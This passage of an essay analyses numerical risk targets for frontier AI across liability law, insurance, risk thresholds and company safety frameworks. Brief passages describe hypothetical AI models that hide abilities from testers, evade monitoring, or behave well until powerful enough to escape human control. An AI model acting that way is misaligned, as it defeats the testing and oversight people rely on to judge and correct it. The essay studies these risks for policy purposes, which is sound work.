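Imagine that a developer aims for its model to contribute to a mass poisoning less than once in 10,000 years, and that someone uses the model for such an attack in its second year. If the risk had been at the limit, the chance of an attack so early would have been about 1 in 5,000, so the developer probably missed its target. The victims would still have to connect the attack to something the developer did wrong:

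| Law | Who must prove what | If the developer's own estimate was above its target | If nobody can tell whether the model met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| US negligence law | Victims: lack of reasonable care, causation and harm | Evidence that the developer knew about the risk | Victims must still identify a precaution that the developer should have taken |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general: a violation of the Act | Possible penalty if the developer's published framework committed it to the target | Possible penalty if the framework promised to demonstrate compliance |
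| EU Product Liability Directive | Victims: a defect, causation and harm, but not carelessness | Evidence of a defect, or a presumption of one if the target was a mandatory safety requirement | Court may presume a defect if one is likely and technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult |

None of these laws contains a maximum probability of harm. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The Act sets numerical thresholds for the severity of the harm but none for its probability.

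SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This may discourage developers from including numerical targets, because a developer that promises a risk below one in a million cannot show it has kept that promise. Promising to run certain tests before release is legally safer. The Act also prohibits misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest but uncertain estimate should be lawful. Victims of a catastrophe cannot claim damages under the Act, but they could cite a developer's framework as evidence in a negligence case.

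The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. In most countries, it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time.

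European courts can take a high failure rate into account even when no numerical limit has been set. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the previous product liability directive, that a pacemaker could be defective because it belonged to a group with an abnormally high risk of failure. The patient did not have to prove that their own device was faulty. A similar argument might work against an AI model that fails much more often than its competitors, but it would need reliable failure rates for the model and its competitors.

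Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already affect what US courts would expect of AI developers. US government guidance suggests having a plan to halt any AI system that poses unacceptable risks, and they think developers without one may already be breaching their duty of care. Victims would also have to show that such a plan would have prevented their injury, which is harder than showing that a radio would have saved the cargo in The T.J. Hooper. The changes Kierans and colleagues recommend to the guidance concern documentation and governance, and none sets a probability.

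### Pricing an AI disaster

Liability gives a developer little reason to prevent a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that courts award punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have caused a catastrophe. Courts would have to estimate the probability of that catastrophe, though Weil did not propose a maximum acceptable probability. Suppose that releasing a model created a one-in-a-million chance of killing 10 million people. At $10 million per life, the expected harm would be $100 million. If the chance were one in 10 million, the expected harm would be $10 million. A court would have to choose between these figures based on expert judgment, and Viscusi found jurors least reliable in this type of case.

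Weil has also argued for compulsory liability insurance, because insurers would risk their own money on their assessments. If a policy covers $1 billion of harm and the insurer expects a claim once in 1,000 years, it must charge at least $1 million a year, or $100,000 if it expects one in 10,000 years. The premium therefore implies a probability, and an insurer that underestimates it may eventually lose money. For a very rare disaster, though, the insurer could collect premiums for decades before anyone discovered the error. The policy would also not cover harm above $1 billion. The US law that limits nuclear operators' liability has the same weakness. Kierans and colleagues noted that a cap on compensation does not limit the damage an accident can do.

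*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposed that the US government have insurers price hypothetical AI disasters, as it already does for terrorist attacks. This could improve estimates of the loss (L) in Hand's formula, but the probability (P) would remain a matter of judgment. Two insurers might agree that a cyberattack would cost $50 billion and still disagree by a factor of 100 about how often to expect one.

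## Proposals for probability targets in frontier AI

Courts and insurers would judge the probability of an AI disaster with very little evidence, often after a developer had released the system. Several researchers want governments or companies to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues made the first detailed case for this in 2024. At a summit in Seoul that May, 16 AI companies had promised to define thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but the agreement let them choose whether to express these as probabilities of harm or model capabilities.

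### A threshold that informs decisions

Koessler and colleagues gave five arguments for risk thresholds. Three apply to numerical targets in general, which give different hazards a common unit, fix a limit in advance and leave a company free to choose its safeguards. They conceded that a company could also compare hazards using risk estimates alone. The other two arguments are that a risk threshold obliges a company to act on its estimates, and that it directly concerns harm to society, whereas a capability threshold may cover an ability that turns out to be harmless.

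They also considered four objections to their proposal. Developers of a general-purpose technology cannot foresee or take responsibility for every use, so regulators would have to limit which harms count, perhaps to single events that cause large-scale harm. Companies might produce artificially low estimates, but regulators could discourage this by asking separate assessors about each step of an attack. People will disagree about how to value lives, future generations and the benefits of AI, but companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model. The fourth objection, that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably, has no such answer, and they called it the main limitation.

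They therefore concluded that risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them. A company that crossed one might have to notify its board or a regulator, or run further tests, instead of automatically stopping the release. Risk thresholds would mainly help set capability thresholds, because testing what a model can do is easier than estimating how much harm will follow.

This compromise weakens some of the original arguments. Koessler and colleagues would let a company keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk if the company has good reason to think the risk estimate is unreliable. At present, a company could say that about almost any risk estimate, so the risk threshold would do little to stop it from explaining away an unwelcome result.

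### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

An invented example shows how the method would work. Suppose a regulator decides that a model may add no more than one mass-casualty biological attack per 10,000 years. Analysts assume that ten groups attempt such an attack each year, and that each has a 1-in-100,000 chance of completing every step without AI. The frequency without the model is then:

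10 × 0.00001 = 0.0001 per year, or one attack in 10,000 years

The model may therefore at most double each group's chance of success. If 10% of groups can grow the pathogen unaided, and the model helps only with that step, the limit is a success rate of 20%. The developer can measure the model's effect by asking people with similar training to attempt a harmless version of the task, half of them with the model's help. A model that raises the success rate to 20% or more needs extra safeguards. If those safeguards deny help to nine groups out of ten, even a model that guaranteed success at that step would add only 0.9 attacks per 10,000 years.

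The result depends heavily on how many groups try:

| Groups that try each year | Attacks without the model | Highest success rate allowed at growing the pathogen | People needed in each half of the trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 years | No limit, since even 100% would comply | None |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 years | 20% | 155 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 years | 11% | 11,600 |

The trial sizes give an 80% chance of detecting an increase to the limit, at 95% confidence. With one group, the developer needs no capability threshold for this step, but with a hundred groups it needs a threshold so strict that a trial could hardly detect a violation. A developer has little idea which row is right. Koessler and colleagues pointed out that governments have the intelligence on malicious actors while companies know what their models can do, so neither could complete this calculation alone.

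The capability threshold in this example also depends on the assumptions that the model attracts no new attackers and helps with only one step. If it helped equally with two steps, the limit at each would be about 14% instead of 20%.

### Margins of safety in the Berkeley recommendations

Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, put more emphasis on what to do when estimates are uncertain. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* argued for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. It covered discrimination, misinformation and economic disruption as well as weapons and cyberattacks. It offered companies and governments a template, and deliberately avoided drawing red lines or giving definitive probabilities.

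They suggested that a developer could compare the threshold with either its average result or the upper end of its confidence interval. In the biological example with ten groups, the threshold allows the model to raise the success rate by up to ten percentage points. Suppose that 10 out of 100 people succeed without the model and 15 out of 100 succeed with it. The best estimate of the increase is 5 points, which is within the limit, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 14 points, which is above it. Raman and colleagues would collect more data when the interval includes the threshold. If the developer tested 400 people with the model and 400 without it and found the same success rates, the upper end would fall to 9.6 points and the model would comply.

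Comparing the upper end of the confidence interval with the threshold gives developers a reason to run larger trials. Using the mean, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 policy does, gives them a weaker incentive. But the interval covers only chance variation in the trial, not uncertainty about whether ten groups or a hundred will attempt an attack.

Raman and colleagues also recommended setting some thresholds as if the model had no safeguards, because users could bypass nearly all the safeguards available at the time. In the example, the developer would then get no credit for denying help to nine groups out of ten. They wanted an especially wide margin for models whose weights anyone can download, since the developer cannot monitor or withdraw them. One suggestion was to set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert.

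Both groups of researchers worried about comparing each new model with those already available. If each release is allowed to add one attack per 10,000 years, 20 releases could add one per 500 years even if each complied with the limit. Koessler and colleagues warned that companies might also justify reckless releases by pointing to the releases they expect from competitors. A limit on the total risk from all models would prevent this, but someone would have to divide it among the companies.

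### Choosing a maximum probability of catastrophe

Many regulators have copied their numbers from other industries. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators commonly limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million per year. Extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk of dying from it equals the probability that it happens. The same limit would therefore allow a one-in-a-million chance of extinction per year.

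Limits on accidents that kill many people at once are harder to copy. Among the industries and countries that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranges from one in a million years to one in 100 billion. Suppose a regulator extended these limits to 8 billion deaths, making the acceptable frequency fall in proportion to the number killed. The least strict limit would become:

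10⁻⁶ × 1,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹³, or once in 8 trillion years

The strictest would be 100,000 times lower still. It is hard to imagine what evidence could support either figure.

Regulators could instead weigh the risks of AI against its benefits. Maritime regulators did something similar when they calculated how much benefit aviation provides per death and applied that ratio to shipping. But they measured benefits by company revenue, which Koessler and colleagues noted would miss many benefits of AI, such as scientific discoveries.

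Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, has named a much higher figure. Fortune (2025) quotes him as saying that even a 1% chance of extinction or a comparable catastrophe is "not acceptable". He gave no time period and did not suggest that a slightly lower risk would be acceptable. If the period were ten years, a 1% chance would be about 0.1% per year, or 1,000 times the usual limit for an individual. His statement is still useful because people can agree on the limit without agreeing how large the risk is.

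### A statistical certificate for one failure in a billion

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) proposed separating the choice of a limit from the test of whether a system meets it. A public authority would set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions in which the system must work, ε. The developer would then use a statistical tool to calculate an upper bound on the system's failure rate. If the bound were no higher than δ, the system would receive a certificate.

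Their example is an automatic braking system that must recognise pedestrians despite glare, a scratched lens or electronic noise. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour, the figure aviation regulators use for catastrophic failures. They give no test results for such a system, so the example illustrates the procedure but does not show that it works at this level.

Their tool, RoMA, takes an image the system has classified correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, for instance with added glare. For each copy, it records the system's confidence in the most plausible wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, either directly or after a mathematical transformation, RoMA calculates how much of the curve lies beyond the point of failure. A second tool, gRoMA, repeats this for a random sample of images, averages the results and adds a margin of error from Hoeffding's inequality.

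Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of n independent results between 0 and 1. The chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more is at most e^(−2nt²). To get a margin of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, the developer needs:

n = ln(100) / (2 × (10⁻⁹)²) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images

At 1,000 images per second, this would take 73 million years. Levy and Perl do not calculate the sample size, though they mention that developers can do so in advance. Counting failures would be far quicker, since 4.6 billion trials without a failure would give the same confidence and take 53 days at that speed. Hoeffding's inequality requires far more trials because it allows for results that vary as widely as possible, while a system that almost never fails gives nearly the same result every time. Even the shorter test would need 4.6 billion independent images that represent real driving.

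The bell curve causes another problem. For a failure probability of one in a billion, the point of failure lies six standard deviations above the average score. The highest score among 1,000 altered copies is usually only a little more than three standard deviations above the average, so the curve beyond that score is extrapolated. If the true spread is 10% wider than the estimate, the failure probability is about 25 times higher. The curve may also miss a separate fault. If one altered copy in a million has glare at an angle that blinds the system, a sample of 1,000 copies would miss this fault 99.9% of the time, and the fitted curve could still give a failure probability of one in a billion. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling may overlook a small but dangerous set of inputs.

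RoMA's estimates were reportedly within 1% of exact calculations for small neural networks. In a test of language models on text with typing errors, the estimates differed from the true values by at most 0.17 percentage points. That accuracy is impressive for failure rates of a few per cent, but an error of 0.17 points is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

The target is also set per hour, while the test measures the probability of failure per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If every misread image caused a failure, a rate of one in a billion per image would mean a failure about every 9,300 hours. A braking system may tolerate a single misread image, so analysts would need to know how often several errors occur in a row. The test starts with images that the system classifies correctly, so a pedestrian the system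 misses even in good conditions does not count as a failure.

Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the certificate does not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar conditions, and that scores from language models often do not follow a bell curve when the input contains typing errors. They overstate the aviation precedent by presenting the software standard DO-178 as proof that complex systems can meet verifiable numerical thresholds. The standard assigns no failure rate to software.

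Their separation of the value judgement from the measurement does not depend on any of this. If an authority publishes δ and ε before anyone tests the system, the developer cannot choose a convenient limit afterwards, and others can repeat the test under the same conditions. NASA lacked such a rule when its officials planned to judge the same capsules by different limits and debris models. The scheme is also practical for more common failures. For a limit of one in 1,000, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 2.3 million images, but 4,600 are enough if no failures occur.

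### Whether anyone can estimate the probability of extinction

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that extinction estimates are too weak to guide governments. They say a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic of an estimate in only three ways, and that all three fail for AI.

An inductive estimate is based on similar past events, as when an insurer uses other drivers' accident records. Forecasters have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it.

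A deductive estimate relies on a trusted model of how the event would happen. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have recorded thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates an asteroid's size to the frequency and effects of impacts. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern AI, and no comparable theory exists for either.

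That leaves subjective estimates, which people might trust if the forecaster had a good record. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and skilled general forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction before 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the general forecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the general forecasters gave figures close to zero. Few participants changed their minds.

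Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a forecaster's record can reveal skill at judging rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. By their calculation, showing that the first is better would take around 100 million forecasts with one common scoring rule and around a trillion with another.

Those numbers depend partly on the test, in which the two forecasters answer different questions and only 1% of the questions concern events with a probability below 1%. A test devoted to rare events would be much quicker. If a forecaster gives a 1% probability to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, then by the rule of three the estimates were probably too high. But someone who predicts rare floods or bank failures well may have no insight into AI, so the lack of similar past events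 remains a serious problem.

They suspect that the estimates are too high because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who fear extinction are more likely to join forecasting communities. They mention reasons for underestimation only in a footnote, because they think that anyone who wants to restrict AI development has to justify the probability used to support the restrictions.

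They object only to using extinction forecasts in public policy. They accept that these forecasts may help companies, and they support forecasts of more measurable things, such as AI's effect on jobs.

### The dispute over a risk above 10%

In September 2026 this argument reached a much larger audience. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported the warning and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low.

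Critics objected to the use of a number. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, argued that the public would mistake it for an expert estimate, although no field has a record of predicting such events. Wright (2026), in *‘P(doom)’ Is Just Vibes Masquerading as Science*, called such figures subjective hunches and noted that Hubinger had once put the "chance of existential risk from AI" at around 80%. The two figures may be compatible, because Wright gives no deadline for the 80% figure, and it may cover outcomes other than everyone's death. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. A numerical safety target would first have to specify which of these outcomes it covers.

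Even people who take the danger seriously doubted that anyone could calculate its probability. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, who called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". According to The News International's *Can we really prevent an AI extinction event?* (2026), an essay on AI safety that Narayanan and Kapoor published that month did not directly address the 10% figure.

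Axios suggested that people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while almost nobody would accept that risk from a plane, a drug or a reactor. These two readings can both be right. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% per year, or roughly 10,000 times the usual limit for an individual. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 1,000 times too high, the risk would still exceed that limit. The general forecasters' median of 0.38% by 2100 averages about 50 in a million per year, which is also well above the limit.

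After the Benzene decision, a regulator could act on an uncertain estimate far above the benchmark, but that regulator had data on leukaemia deaths among exposed workers. Extinction estimates have no comparable data behind them, so they could be wrong by any factor. The gap between these estimates and the benchmark is therefore a reason for concern only to people who already give the forecasters some credence.

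### Whether a target needs an estimate

Someone can reject every published estimate of extinction risk and still think that a 1% chance would be too high. An estimate needs support from data or a tested model, whereas a target needs a defensible judgement about what people should have to accept, considering the harm, the benefits and who receives them. Narayanan and Kapoor show that the estimates lack support, but not that one limit is as good as another.

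A target avoids a danger they describe, which is that multiplying probabilities by deaths can make even a tiny chance of extinction seem to justify almost any sacrifice. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of this reasoning in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He is unsure how large the risk is, but writes that reducing it by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, a one-in-a-million risk still amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. A target sets a point below which society accepts the remaining risk, as the nuclear safety goals did.

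Nobody can use a target as a pass-or-fail test without estimating the risk, so if extinction risk cannot be estimated, an extinction target cannot be used that way. This problem is less serious for a target on biological attacks, because developers can measure how much a model helps with some of the steps, even if they still have to guess the number of attackers.

A target can also show how far the evidence falls short. Kaur analysed a test in which 520 prompts produced no harmful answers. For a target of one harmful answer in a million, that evidence is about 5,700 times too weak. The comparison needs no estimate of the true rate. A regulator could use it to decide how much more testing to ask for, or to conclude that testing alone will never be enough.

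Finally, a target can place the burden of proof on the developer. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want restrictions, because they believe a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. One reader of their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor cannot be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase it.

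A legislature can shift the burden of proving safety to companies, as the US Congress did for drugs. In 1937 a US company sold a medicine containing a poisonous solvent without testing it for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a similar system for frontier AI, in which the regulator would list specific requirements for each model and the developer would plan experiments to show that the model meets them. According to the paper, two of the main difficulties are writing a complete list of requirements and designing reliable experiments.

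Drug companies can run clinical trials, but no known experiment could show that a model's chance of causing extinction is below one in a million, so requiring such proof would amount to a ban. Some people want a ban, and they would make a clearer case by arguing for it openly, since debating whether the limit should be one in a million or one in ten million would make no practical difference.

A regulator could set more useful targets for smaller disasters. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast harms from AI, from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of 10% of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can check forecasts of smaller losses in time, unlike these, and a regulator could compare the same losses with a target.

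Astronomers can extrapolate from small asteroids to large ones because the same physics governs both. A record of AI-assisted cyberattacks might similarly help predict larger attacks by the same kinds of people. It would be much less useful for predicting the actions of an AI system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to escape human control, because such a system might not cause any smaller disasters first.

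## What AI companies and regulators use at present

The three leading AI companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, do not appear to have published a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe. They rely mainly on capability thresholds, then judge whether the risk that remains after safeguards is acceptable. European regulators allow the same approach. It does not require anyone to estimate the chance of extinction, but outsiders can rarely tell when a company has accepted too much risk.

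### How the companies define unacceptable risk

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company intends to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses in one incident, the same severity thresholds as California's SB 53. OpenAI estimates the probability of such harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over a model. But to release a model, it requires the remaining risk to be within "acceptable levels", and it gives no probability for these. It decides whether the risk is acceptable by considering capability tiers, safety margins and the evidence as a whole.

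OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework covers larger disasters, with thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Under it, OpenAI does not release a model with "High" capability until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A model with "Critical" capability also requires safeguards during development. If safeguards left a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster, two executives could both follow the policy and still disagree about whether that risk was sufficiently small.

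Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to match each level of capability with required safeguards, and the company promised to pause if it could not put them in place in time. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, explains that Anthropic dropped this promise in February 2026. The company now publishes regular risk reports, in which it rates "the overall level of risk" in words and explains whether it considers the risk justified. According to a commentary on the latest report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low". Without the pause commitment, it is unclear which rating would oblige Anthropic to stop.

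Google DeepMind uses "critical capability levels", which it sets by analysing the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. In the September 2025 version of its framework, several of these levels refer to additional expected harm on a severe scale, but Google DeepMind did not state how much expected harm would be too much.

Other companies' policies have the same gap. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and found that almost none set a quantitative limit on risk. This departs from standard risk management, in which an organisation chooses its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warned that emerging AI safety practices often fit poorly with established methods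 and may undermine them.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harms the models could cause. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

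The Code separates estimating a risk from deciding whether to accept it. A company must estimate the probability and severity of each systemic risk, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or in numbers, such as a percentage and a range of losses. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the company defines tiers based on what a model can do. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached.

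The company must also explain why its tiers would keep risk acceptable, and leave a safety margin for errors in testing and for later improvements in the model's abilities. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it may not proceed. Because the Code sets no maximum probability, each company writes its own standard and judges its own compliance. The European Commission receives the company's framework but does not approve it in advance. The US Part 53 rule for new reactors also lets applicants propose a measure of risk, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission must accept the measure before it grants a licence.

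The Commission gained the power to enforce these parts of the AI Act on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test models and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The Commission could fairly easily act against a company that released a model in breach of its own tiers. Acting against a company that had followed lenient tiers would be much harder, because the Commission would have to show that the tiers were too lenient without a figure to compare them with.

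### Safety cases and Amodei's proposal

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for the safety cases it wants to require before major training runs. According to IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report, several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safety cases as part of the company's process and added reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before its public release.

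A training run fails this test if a manager is not persuaded, and the guidelines do not tie that decision to a probability. A veto protects against one overconfident manager, but it doesn't help if all the managers have a financial interest in the same answer. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called safety cases for training an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

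OpenAI does set numerical targets for things it can measure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that OpenAI's new monitoring system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and requires about 20% more computing. Anyone with access can stage an incident and time the alert. The nuclear regulator's limit on core damage is a similar subsidiary objective, but analysts can work out roughly how it relates to the risk of death. Nobody has published a calculation linking a 30-minute alert to a probability of catastrophe.

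In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles, the first of which is mandatory risk assessment. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that a company would have to assess the risk whenever it began developing a model or deployed one internally. A federal agency or a licensed organisation would check the assessment. The government would block new models that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security.

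A company would therefore fail by letting its safeguards fall behind its models' capabilities. Amodei wrote that the right choices could make the risks "very small", but an auditor would need to know how small. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders similarly wrote that companies should have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each capability threshold, but did not specify what would be sufficient. If Congress passed a law in these terms, auditors would probably set the acceptable level of risk themselves, case by case.

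### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

Koessler and colleagues noted that capabilities are easier to test than the probability of harm. Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, gave another reason in 2024 for basing limits on capabilities. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still agree on what to do if a model becomes able to help a novice make a biological weapon, even if one of them expects that ability next year and another never expects it. A probability limit would force them to settle that disagreement first.

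These are good reasons to use capabilities as the trigger for action. But a company still has to decide what level of capability should trigger action, and how much protection is enough once a model reaches it. Both decisions require a view about the probability of harm, even if nobody writes it down.

### Moving baselines, uneven strictness and revised thresholds

Companies often judge a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what people can already do without it. Koessler's and Raman's groups both warned that small increases can add up if this baseline includes the latest AI models.

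OpenAI avoids this problem in one of its tiers, which compares the help a model gives with biological and chemical weapons to the help available from 2021 tools. However, its lowest tier for cyberattacks refers to "publicly available resources", which improve every year. When OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it also reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such adjustment and to check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

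There seems to be no public example of OpenAI using that clause, but Anthropic has acted on similar reasoning. GovAI reports that Anthropic dropped its pause commitment partly because some commitments make sense only if competitors match them. A company that stopped alone might fall behind, which Anthropic thinks would be bad for safety. This argument may be correct, but every company can make it at the same time. Anthropic also turned some planned protections into recommendations for the whole industry, though it did not weaken those already in place.

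The rules also differ between hazards. OpenAI applies one definition of severe harm to four kinds of risk, but its tiers for them are at very different stages:

| Hazard | What puts a model in the middle of three tiers | State of the tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | It removes obstacles that keep small groups from expanding their attacks | In use, with measurable thresholds |
| Biological and chemical weapons | It gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat | In use, with a 2021 baseline |
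| Loss of control | It matches a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade monitoring | Exploratory, except for AI that improves itself |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No tiers; OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring after release |

Suppose a model in the middle cyber tier had a 10% chance per year of contributing to a $1 billion attack, and a model in the middle biological tier had a 0.1% chance per year of contributing to 50 deaths. OpenAI's definition treats these losses as equivalent, so the biological tier would be 100 times stricter. Outsiders cannot check whether the real tiers differ by that much, because OpenAI has not published risk estimates for them. Expressing both risks in a common unit would reveal such a difference, which is one of the main arguments for risk thresholds.

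Companies also revise thresholds as their models approach them. Anthropic changed its security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before it first had to apply the standard to a new model. The revised standard no longer required it to protect the model's weights from some of the employees who worked with them. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons so that it would "better track the threat model of concern". By August it had also changed its threshold for automated AI research. Models were by then scoring so highly on its main tests in that area that the results were of little use for judging how close they were to the threshold.

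OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, after concluding that its Astra model might have reached the critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI did not use the rewrite to avoid the threshold, although the timing looks suspicious. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model had reached the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

Some of these revisions may have been improvements, since a company learns more about a danger as its models get closer to it, but outsiders cannot easily tell an improvement from a loosening that suits the company. If Anthropic had published the probability of harm that its old threshold was supposed to prevent, reviewers could have asked whether the new threshold allowed a higher one. The company could still have changed its assumptions, as NASA's treatment of its crew capsules shows, but it would have had to explain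 the change in terms of risk.

### The criticism from MIRI

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, raised the more fundamental objection that none of the five companies' frameworks it reviewed, the latest from March 2025, stated how much remaining risk was acceptable or provided for estimating probabilities. They wrote the essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that superintelligent AI would probably be disastrous, but it represents only their own views.

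Critics of threshold policies argue that a list of known dangers is a poor substitute for an estimate of the total risk. A company could guard perfectly against every danger on its list and still cause a disaster that nobody had thought of. It could also miss a dangerous ability that is on the list, because a test shows only what testers managed to get a model to do, and a capable model might hide other abilities. A threshold policy works only if someone notices in time when a model crosses the threshold. The critics think companies that rely on these policies claim to understand more than they do.

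Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models might be dangerous, but left this risk out of its commitments because it did not understand it well enough. Collman and colleagues replied that a well-supported estimate putting the risk below some percentage would justify leaving it out, but that not understanding a risk is a reason for more caution. They want companies to publish an estimate for every source of risk, including unknown ones, even if the numbers are guesses. They expect critics to attack those numbers, and think this is the main reason to publish them.

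OpenAI now treats test results as a lower bound on what a model can do, and it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. In its risk reports, Anthropic discusses the limits of its evidence and the possibility of undetected misalignment. Neither company has stated how much risk it would accept.

Collman and colleagues cite NASA as a mature organisation that publishes both its estimates and its limits. But NASA managers once claimed a risk of 1 in 100,000, and the agency's later estimates depended heavily on disputed assumptions. An AI company that published a probability for unknown dangers could pick almost any figure. Publishing it would still help critics, who could ask what evidence supported it, but it might reassure people who did not ask.

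### What Anthropic's verbal estimates mean

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains one of the most detailed public risk assessments of an AI system. Its section on misalignment rests on eight main claims, including that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone undetected. Anthropic supports this claim with four arguments. Its experience with earlier models and its tests of the current ones each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Its experiments with deliberately flawed training and its review of how it trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely".

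How much these arguments prove together depends on whether they are independent. Suppose that a reader takes "unlikely" to mean 15% and "somewhat unlikely" to mean 30%, and that each figure is what the argument would imply for someone who started at 50:50. If the arguments are independent, the reader can multiply the odds:

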